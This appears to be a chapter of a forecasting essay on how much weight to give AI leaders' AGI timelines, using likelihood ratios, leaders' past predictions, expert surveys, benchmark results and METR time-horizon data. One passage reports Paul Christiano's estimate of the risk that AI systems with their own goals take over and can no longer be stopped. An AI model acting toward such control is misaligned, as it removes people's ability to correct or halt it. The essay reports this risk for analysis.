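Share prices and adoption can move in opposite directions. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and took until 2015 to regain its peak. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%. But the number of internet users worldwide rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. Investors had been wrong about which companies would make money and how soon, but the prediction that the internet would transform shopping and communication was right.

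Companies can also raise money without a working product. Brooks describes a 2022 report that predicted air taxis would bring in $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025. The actual figure was zero, and Volocopter, a German company that had raised $352 million, went into receivership.

A fall in AI investment could still delay AGI, because developers need money for computing power. CFG's report notes that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent nearly $170 billion on AI in the first nine months of 2024, and that some analysts expected OpenAI to need outside money until 2029. As an illustration, if AGI requires a training run with 1,000 times as much computing power as today's largest, fourfold annual growth in the largest runs would get developers there in about five years. If a crash cut annual growth to 1.5-fold, they would need about 17 years, and if growth stopped for three years and then recovered,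 they would need about eight. The delay would be smaller if researchers found more efficient methods or if the survivors of a crash could buy data centres cheaply. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, a shortage of computing power might matter less than the loss of researchers.

A crash would be weak evidence about how hard AGI is to build. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far, and that a crash has a 40% chance of happening if AGI is near and a 60% chance if it is far. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a crash raises the forecaster's probability for distant AGI only from 50% to 60%. A crash should change the forecast more if investors left because several expensive new models were hardly better than the old ones. But the evidence would then be the models' poor performance, which the forecaster could have taken into account before prices fell.

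## Deciding how far to discount AI company leaders' timelines

Forecasters have good reason to discount the dates that AI company leaders give for AGI. Discounting a date means giving it less weight relative to other evidence. This is easy to confuse with expecting AGI later than that other evidence suggests.

### Why leaders tend to give early dates

Predicting an early date for AGI helps an AI company raise money and compete for researchers, and it attracts more attention than a later, more tentative prediction. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, and its value then slipped towards $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Investors would be unlikely to pay that much if they didn't expect AI to improve, so the company's leaders have a lot to lose if people stop expecting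 rapid progress.

Leaders also face few consequences for being wrong. Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* (2026) points out that venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few huge successes to cover the losses. Investors with that strategy have more use for a bold founder than a cautious one.

Many founders are sincerely too optimistic. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, a 1988 paper by Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg, reports a survey of 2,994 new business owners in the US. Of these, 81% gave their own business at least a 7 in 10 chance of success, and 33% were certain it would succeed. Only 39% gave such good odds to other businesses like theirs. The owners took the inside view of their own company, and came closer to the outside view only when judging others.

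Selection can produce early dates even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose 100 equally well-informed researchers disagree about AGI, and ten of them expect it within five years. Those ten have the strongest reason to found a company that tries to build it, so a reporter who interviews founders will hear early dates whether or not the other 90 researchers are right. Anthropic's history fits this pattern. According to Nolan, most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, so many of them were worried about advanced AI before they had any financial stake in it. That is a reason to attribute their views less to salesmanship and more to selection.

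Leaders in other fields have had similar incentives and been badly wrong. In 2001 the inventor Dean Kamen was preparing to launch the Segway, a self-balancing scooter. According to Prospect, John Doerr, whose venture capital firm had invested $38 million, said the scooter might be bigger than the internet. Kamen expected to make 10,000 a week by the end of 2002, but when the company recalled every Segway in 2006, there were only about 23,500.

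Elizabeth Holmes told investors that her blood-testing company, Theranos, would have revenue of more than $100 million in 2014. US regulators later put the figure at little more than $100,000, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors. Elon Musk also failed to deliver the million Tesla robotaxis he had promised by 2020.

Of these cases, only Holmes's was a fraud, because she lied about what her technology could do. Musk underestimated an engineering problem, and Kamen built a scooter that worked but that few people wanted. Mark Zuckerberg was evidently sincere about virtual reality, since he renamed his company Meta in 2021 and spent tens of billions of dollars on the idea. Early in 2026, Meta closed three virtual-reality game studios and laid off 1,000 people. Spending money on a prediction shows that a leader believes it, but not that the leader is right. These cases were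 also chosen because they failed, so they can't show how often leaders' predictions fail.

### What an interested claim is worth

A forecaster can work out the size of the discount with a likelihood ratio. Suppose the forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, then hears a company leader predict exactly that. If AGI really is that close, the leader would predict it with a probability of 0.9. If it isn't, optimism and the need for money would still lead the leader to predict it with a probability of 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds were 1 to 9 and become 1.5 to 9, so the new probability is:

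1.5/(1.5 + 9) ≈ 14%

The result depends on how the leader would behave if AGI were far away:

| What the leader says | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI in three years", whatever the truth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| "AGI in three years", from a biased leader | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| "AGI in three years", from a careful leader | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 33% |
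| "AGI is not near", from the biased leader | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3% |

If a leader would claim that AGI is near whether or not it is, the claim should leave the forecast at 10%. The claim should lower the forecast only if the leader is *more* likely to make it when AGI is far away than when it is near. This could happen. A company that is running out of money might exaggerate the most, while one that had nearly built AGI might keep quiet to avoid attention from rivals and governments. But a skeptic needs evidence that leaders behave this way before going below 10%, because a financial interest alone is only a reason to ignore the claim.

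The last row shows that a biased leader's denial is much more informative than their prediction. In November 2024 an interviewer asked Sam Altman what he was excited about for 2025, and he answered "AGI". Two months later, with rumours of a breakthrough spreading online, he wrote on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and told people to "cut your expectations 100x". The second statement deserves more weight because people raising money rarely ask the public to lower its expectations.

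Agreement among several leaders may be little more evidence than one leader's view. If three leaders gave independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 3.4 and the forecast would rise from 10% to 27%. But seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and both companies seek money from investors who want to hear the same claims. If the second and third leaders would have agreed with the first anyway, the forecast should rise only to about 14%.

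A change in a leader's forecast can be more useful than the forecast itself. If a leader's timeline shortens from ten years to three, a constant desire to attract investors doesn't explain the change. The forecaster should still check that this desire hasn't become stronger, as it might in the months before a share sale.

### Leaders' predictions that have come due

The figures of 0.9 and 0.6 are illustrative. A forecaster who wants better ones can check how leaders' earlier predictions turned out. The statements below come from interviews with the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an event at the Council on Foreign Relations, and the leaders' own posts.

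| Leader, date and source | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020, *New York Times* | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2025 | Missed |
| Hassabis, July 2021, DeepMind's blog | Structures for "almost every sequenced protein known to science" in the coming months | About 2022 | Right, after a year |
| Amodei, August 2023, Patel's podcast | A model that seems "basically like a generally well educated human" could come in "two or three years" | August 2026 | Mostly right |
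| Musk, March 2024, X | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025, his blog | AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Partly right |
| Hassabis, January 2025, *Financial Times* | "By the end of this year, we'll have our first drug" in trials | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed for the industry |
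| Amodei, same event | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" in 12 months | March 2026 | Missed for the industry |
| Altman, June 2025, his blog | Systems that can "figure out novel insights" will likely arrive in 2026 | End of 2026 | Right |

Three of the nine were right or mostly right, one was partly right, and five missed. This is not a fair sample of what they predicted.

A forecast's score depends on its exact wording. In 2023, Amodei forecast that within two to three years a model would seem human-level to somebody who talked to it for an hour or so. Henshall reported this as a forecast of "human-level" AI, which sounds like AGI and would count as a miss under a strict definition. Nobody ran exactly that hour-long test, but in 2025 people took GPT-4.5 for a human in most five-minute chats, and later models were better.

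Amodei's forecast about code shows a different problem. In October 2025 he said it had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. He had predicted his own company's progress fairly well, but most programmers worked elsewhere and changed their habits more slowly. Similarly, programmers adopted Altman's agents quickly, but by Gartner's count most organisations had not.

Altman's prediction about novel insights did better. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Altman's prediction was about what AI could do in a laboratory and did not depend on how quickly others adopted the technology. Hassabis's drug, by contrast, still had to go through slow preparations for human trials, and a year later he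 moved the date to the end of 2026.

Musk has the worst record of the four. Besides his two misses in the table, his May 2024 prediction of "Next year" also failed, and his later prediction of 2026 had less than a month left at the start of December. Someone who predicts "next year" every year will eventually be right, but the correct prediction will be no more informative than the earlier ones. A likelihood ratio close to 1 seems fair for Musk's dates.

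The other three leaders had made no firm AGI prediction whose date had passed. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that what he calls powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer, a prediction that almost no outcome could contradict. The record therefore doesn't directly test the leaders' AGI dates, but it justifies taking these leaders fairly seriously on what their own laboratories will soon produce and much less seriously on how quickly the world will use it.

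### Insiders with less to gain

To separate knowledge from salesmanship, forecasters can ask people who understand the technology but don't need investors. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He said then that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports on his remarks in November 2026 at a lecture series in Toronto named after him. He said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He also admitted that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming that smarter neural networks would be a good thing.

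Hinton has little reason to invent such an admission. But he was also wrong in 2016 about how soon AI would replace radiologists, and although he worked part-time for Google then, he had nothing obvious to gain from that prediction. Experts can underestimate the remaining work without any financial motive.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, spoke at the same event. He began by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. In a podcast published the following week, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. Constantin reports that he also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down.

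Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sat on its safety committee, though Field describes him as a former OpenAI researcher, which makes him sound like an outsider. He said he was speaking as a private citizen. He wanted laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought might take six to 12 months. Such a pause would be expensive for OpenAI, so a wish to promote the company is a poor explanation for his recommendation.

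Christiano may have other biases, since he has spent much of his career on the dangers of AI and an early date makes that work more urgent. Researchers and campaigners who warn about AI also need donations, staff and attention, so criticising the companies doesn't make them neutral.

Christiano's reasons are more useful than his estimate. He pointed to the mathematical results and to findings by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Forecasters can examine this evidence directly, and those who already have should not count it again because Christiano found it convincing. METR also grew out of a research group that Christiano founded, so his view and its findings are less independent than they appear.

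Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who proposed a minimum rate for technological surprises, had a clearer conflict between his financial interests and his opinions. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. At the time he left, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. His refusal strongly suggests that he was not trying to raise the company's value, but it isn't evidence that his forecast was accurate.

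#### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own employees and the American public similar questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) published the results in *The AI expectations gap*. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults. It also adds the figures below for average work time and economic growth.

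| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own work time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |
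| Median US growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into an economic model, so the figures depend on the model as well as the answers.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, and they saw a similar connection between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. They disagreed mainly about how much better AI would become. A sales motive doesn't easily explain the gap of 91% to 39%, because most of these employees don't raise money or give speeches, and predicting that AI will do most of their own work would be a strange way to promote themselves.

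But the employees are not independent observers either. People who think AI will amount to little rarely apply to Anthropic, and those who lose faith in it may leave. Its staff also do a lot of programming, which AI is unusually good at, so they may expect the same progress in jobs they know less well. On the other hand, they see new models before the public does and use them more effectively, so some of their optimism may come from better information.

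The company could learn more by asking recruits for a forecast before they start and again a year later. If they arrive with early dates, selection is probably the main explanation. If their dates become earlier after they join, they have either learned something or absorbed their colleagues' opinions, and the company could tell which only by scoring the forecasts.

There is some evidence against a general bias among people who work in the industry. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), whose panel included technical staff at leading AI companies, found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. The optimism may therefore be concentrated in a few laboratories. But "industry" is a broad category, and its average could hide a small number of very optimistic people.

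### LEAP's comparison with lab leaders

Murphy and colleagues noted that leaders of the top laboratories were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by dates from 2026 to 2029. The researchers' panel of 339 experts mostly rejected such short timelines.

The panel considered three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, which came closest to the leaders' claims, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cancer cures. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the first version of the LEAP report, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% probability and the slow scenario 28%.

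The panel had not given those probabilities. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. This is like predicting a candidate's share of the vote, where a forecaster who expects the candidate to get 55% may think they have a 90% chance of winning.

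An example adapted from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a panelist thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if progress had not been. If this panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the share to predict is:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%

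In the other direction, a predicted share of 23% would imply only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. Some panelists probably misread the question and gave their own probability instead, as one superforecaster admitted doing. The 23% average therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can recover the panel's real probability from it.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording within weeks. The report now gives 23% as the average predicted share of panelists who will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended the original design because the institute can score a prediction about the panel's vote but has no objective way to decide whether progress was "rapid". He also argued that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. Both points are fair, but this question came closest to addressing whether the leaders were right.

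Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed great progress. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and the survey offered no option in which AI barely improved. These choices might have led panelists to treat large advances as the minimum. One of the report's researchers replied that the team had asked panelists for the *best match*, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

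The objection about anchoring is reasonable, but events have weakened the claim that the slow scenario was too ambitious. In a comment under titotal's article, Bouchard guessed that AI had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching that scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030. In the scenario, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems". A year after the survey came out, AI systems were producing hundreds of such solutions in mathematics. The household robots were a separate problem, and the lack of one machine could keep the whole scenario from coming true.

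The panel's 2026 forecast of AGI is a better comparison with the leaders' dates, because panelists were asked for a probability and a year. The median expert's date was 2050, at least two decades after the leaders' dates. That gap is too large to be explained away by a flawed question or the leaders' financial interests, so a forecaster has to look at how AI has been progressing.

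## Testing whether deep learning still belonged among overhyped technologies

By October 2022, when the XPT closed, deep learning had a ten-year record that anyone could check. Deep learning trains *neural networks*, programs made of many simple connected units, by adjusting the connections until the program does well on a large set of examples. A forecaster who wondered whether deep learning was overhyped, as fusion and expert systems had been, could compare its record with theirs without relying on company leaders' predictions.

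### Six signs to look for

A technology is probably more than a promise if:

1. it improves steadily on tests that outsiders designed;
2. other teams can reproduce the results;
3. the same performance keeps getting cheaper;
4. people keep using it without a subsidy;
5. it succeeds at tasks that people chose after its developers had built it;
6. it reaches milestones before the dates forecasters gave.

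Each sign makes some kind of exaggeration harder. Developers who design their own test can pick one that suits them, and a demonstration that nobody can repeat may have depended on luck or staging, as Winograd's did. Repeat customers have found the technology worth paying for. A task chosen after the system was built exposes any tailoring to a known test.

The table scores five technologies using information available to forecasters in October 2022. "Nanotechnology" here means Drexler's molecular assemblers. The scores for expert systems describe the 1980s, when companies were buying them.

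| Sign | Fusion | Nanotechnology | Blockchain | Expert systems | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains on outside tests | Yes, but slower after the 1990s | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reproducible results | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Falling cost | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unsubsidised repeat use | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Success on later tasks | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
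| Milestones ahead of forecasts | No | No | No | No | Partly |

These scores are judgements, and some are open to dispute. Fusion had a standard measure of progress, the triple product, but by October 2022 scientists at NIF had failed for more than a year to repeat their record shot of August 2021. Blockchain software works the same way for anyone who installs it, and people invented new tokens to run on existing networks, but fees jumped whenever a network got busy. Expert systems saved DEC money every year, but each new system needed its own hand-written rules.

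The checklist also has a hindsight problem. Someone who knows how well deep learning did after 2022 will tend to choose criteria that it meets. One safeguard is to try the list on other technologies. Nuclear fission would have failed most of the criteria at the start of 1939, and so would driverless cars in 2018, two years before Waymo opened its service to the public. A technology can therefore score poorly and still succeed. A good score is still evidence against calling a technology an empty promise, because it shows that the technology already works at something.

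### Deep learning's record up to October 2022

Academics ran the ImageNet competition every year from 2010 to 2017. Programs had five guesses to identify what was in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. The winner's error rate fell only from 28% to 26% between 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto cut it to 15%, while the best rival was at 26%. Other teams switched to neural networks, and the winning error rate fell to 3.6% in 2015 and 2.3% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a researcher who had practised the task.

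A computer program beat a top human player at Go in 2016, well before most people expected. Deep learning's next big success was in biology. A protein is a chain that folds into a complicated shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has asked teams to predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so entrants cannot look up the answers. On the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score was about 40 out of 100 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020. By mid-2022, DeepMind had released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins.

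While these programs each did one job, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, could attempt many. Its developers had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions. That September, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 44%, when guessing would give 25% and experts in each subject would get about 90%. The score was remarkable for a program whose developers had never seen the test.

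Researchers also found that they could predict part of this improvement. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured a language model's *loss*, which is lower when the model predicts text better. When they used computing power *C* efficiently, the loss *L* followed a simple curve:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. This pattern held as computing power increased more than a millionfold. In March 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. By correcting this, it produced a better model with the same amount of computing power.

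Costs also fell. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated that by 2019, matching the performance of the 2012 ImageNet winner took 44 times less computing power than it had in 2012. Cheaper chips reduced costs further. Other groups could reproduce the main results, and by July 2022 both Meta and an international group of volunteers had released language models about as large as GPT-3.

The evidence on unsubsidised use is strong for deep learning as a whole. By late 2020 Google was using a neural language model on almost every English-language search, and its search business made large profits. The evidence was much weaker for products built on models like GPT-3, which had few paying customers in October 2022. The record on milestones was mixed, because driverless cars and automated radiology also relied on deep learning and were both late.

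### Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, offered prizes on the forecasting site Hypermind for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. The first forecasts came due on 30 June 2022, four months before the XPT closed:

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
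| MMLU | Pass exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognise images that someone has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. In a workshop talk later that year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) said MATH was the bigger surprise. The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Progress was about three years ahead of their forecasts.

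Steinhardt had thought even the forecast for 2025 was surprisingly high. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. The group had also found that larger models improved on it only very slowly, and thought substantial progress would need better algorithms.

The timing of the result makes the miss look more decisive than it was. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google published it on the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the official score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. They would still have been wrong the next year, since they expected only 21% by June 2023.

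Weak incentives don't explain the miss either. The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard for an average payout of about $20 a question, but Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety group about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be any higher.

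Steinhardt then listed ways models might improve and registered his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the results landed at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Forecasters on Metaculus did about as well, while those on Hypermind were again far too low on MMLU. So someone who looked at what was driving progress could make a decent forecast a year ahead.

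The first results were public in time for the XPT, and at least one participant used them. In a comment Steinhardt quotes, this forecaster said everyone in the contest had greatly underestimated progress on MATH and called it "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Team 343 had made a similar point about milestones in general. A participant who had read only about past failures would have missed the most recent evidence on whether AI forecasts were too high or too low.

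### Whether deep learning should have left the class

The case for no longer counting deep learning as an overhyped technology rests on its long and varied record, since a single surprising result might be a fluke. Over the ten years to October 2022, the same basic method had succeeded at recognising photographs, playing Go, predicting protein shapes and writing text, and people outside the laboratories had designed most of the tests. Team 341's rationale in the XPT, which Hadshar reproduces, listed major progress over five years in almost every standard branch of AI, including vision, speech, language and planning.

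Other teams had serious objections. Team 343 pointed out that earlier approaches had also advanced quickly before reaching their limits. Neural networks are a better example of this than expert systems. They attracted enthusiasm in the late 1950s and again in the late 1980s, and both times most researchers moved on to other methods. Neural networks recovered when researchers had far more data and much faster chips. Expert systems are a poor example because their growth in the 1980s was mainly in sales, and no outside test showed the programs getting steadily better.

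This history suggests that progress might stall again if developers ran short of data or computing power. Team 341 cited a projection that if the existing trend continued, the largest training runs would cost about $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could pay. In October 2022, researchers at Epoch estimated that developers might use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. These arguments were better than the general warning about S-curves because they included a specific limit and a date.

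CFG also warns that companies can tune a model for a particular benchmark or report only its best results. This has happened on ImageNet. In 2015 its organisers barred a team from the Chinese company Baidu for a year because it had secretly made far more test submissions than the rules allowed.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley measured how much this mattered. In 2019 they collected new photographs, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, and found that existing programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on them. But the programs that did best on the old photographs also did best on the new ones, and each gain on the old set went with a slightly larger gain on the new set. The published scores were inflated, but the improvement was real. The objection is even weaker for CASP, whose entrants could not have known the answers.

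The teams also argued that the last part of the problem would be the hardest. One member of team 343 expected the last 5% to be much more difficult than the first 95%. Team 337 suspected that much recent progress was "low-hanging fruit", citing the use of machine learning in materials science. Driverless cars fit this pattern very well, but ImageNet and protein folding don't fit it well, since programs passed a practised human on ImageNet and came close to laboratory accuracy on protein folding without a long pause.

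Steinhardt's contest provides a little more evidence for this objection. Progress fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, the one with deliberately altered images, which tests whether a program still works in unusual conditions. Cars and medical systems need that kind of reliability, and average scores are a poor measure of it. A shortfall of four percentage points on one benchmark is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the evidence from cars.

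Finally, fusion had a rising curve too, so a skeptic could fairly object to any case that rests only on a graph. The objection is weaker when the other five signs are considered, because deep learning, unlike fusion, was already earning money in October 2022. Still, scores on ImageNet and MATH did not show when to expect AGI, just as fusion's triple product did not show when a power plant would open.

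By the closing date, it was a mistake to treat deep learning as another overhyped technology that had delivered little. Skeptics could reasonably argue that it was overpraised in particular applications or that it might stall, but they needed evidence about deep learning itself, because fusion and blockchain no longer resembled it closely enough to support those claims.

### Why this did not make AGI near

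Even if AI is not an empty promise, AGI may not arrive soon, because a technology's achievements so far do not establish how much work remains. The aeroplane was not an empty promise in 1910, but regular passenger flights across the Atlantic were still almost 30 years away.

A forecaster in 2022 could use the scaling law to reliably predict how far a model's loss, its error in predicting text, would fall if developers used 1,000 times as much computing power. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by about 0.89, so three would reduce it by about 29%. But nobody knew what loss a model would need to do an accountant's job, or whether any loss would be low enough, so forecasters couldn't use the scaling law to estimate how far away AGI was.

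The XPT teams saw this and disagreed about how to fill the gap. Team 343 described the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs, and noted that its growing popularity was making early dates more credible. Members of team 337 thought that current research was "a dead end for AGI". Team 341 worried that most problems would have no training data because most human behaviour has never been digitised. The record up to 2022 was compatible with all three claims about what separated existing systems from AGI.

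Taking deep learning out of the overhyped class therefore removes a reason to give AGI a very low probability, but it isn't a reason to give it a high one. In the earlier worked example, it shifts weight towards technologies with a measured record, and four of the ten in that class still missed their ten-year milestone. A forecaster could have accepted everything in the table above and still given AGI by 2030 a probability of 5% or 10%. To go down to 1%, they would have needed some confidence about what was missing and how long it would take to find.

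### How the objections stood in late 2026

Deep learning had not stalled. METR tracks progress with a measure from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who timed skilled people on a range of software and research tasks. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that the model completes half the time. The best public model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best model reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

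Developers avoided the predicted shortage of text partly by changing how they trained models. From 2024 they released *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. They improved these with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI progress sped up around when these models appeared. The skeptics who said in 2022 that more computing power alone would not be enough may have been right, but the long delay they expected did not happen, because the new method came within about two years and was itself a form of deep learning.

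Forecasters have examined METR's measure closely, and its trend has held up better than its individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at METR's doubling rate that is only about four months of progress, so it matters much less for timelines than it sounds.

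A deeper problem is that hours are not a natural unit of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvement, so the shape of a curve cannot show whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The scale is more regular above half an hour, which makes the recent trend somewhat more trustworthy than the early one.

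Even specialists have struggled to forecast this measure. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She called the earlier forecast much too conservative because a model released in February already had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast, although the tasks had become harder by then. The February model was weak grounds for such a large revision because its estimated horizon had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

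Progress was no longer consistently ahead of forecasts, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult math problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and for a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual). These misses were much smaller than the one on MATH in 2022, which suggests that forecasters had learned to expect rapid progress.

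#### Training for the test

Scores rose quickly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields compiled by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Long Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in a January 2025 paper and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools such as a search engine.

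Those figures overstate the improvement somewhat. The organisers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which guaranteed a low starting score, and the later score was easier to achieve because the model could use tools. The exam is also public, so developers know what kind of question to prepare for. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October when the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it a refined version with 1,000 questions.

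The mathematical results from 2026 are much better evidence, because a developer can't train a model on an answer that nobody has. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes who deserves credit for the method but does not dispute the result.

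Mathematicians had chosen these problems decades before anyone built the systems, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, so the problems meet the fifth sign on the checklist about as well as anything could. By the end of 2026, it was no longer plausible, at least in mathematics, that AI systems could only repeat what their developers had trained them to do.

#### The hardest part

The objection about the last part of the problem held up best. Developers can use reinforcement learning on proofs and programs because a computer can check a proof or run a program's tests. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to work whose quality takes judgement or years to assess, such as choosing what to research next.

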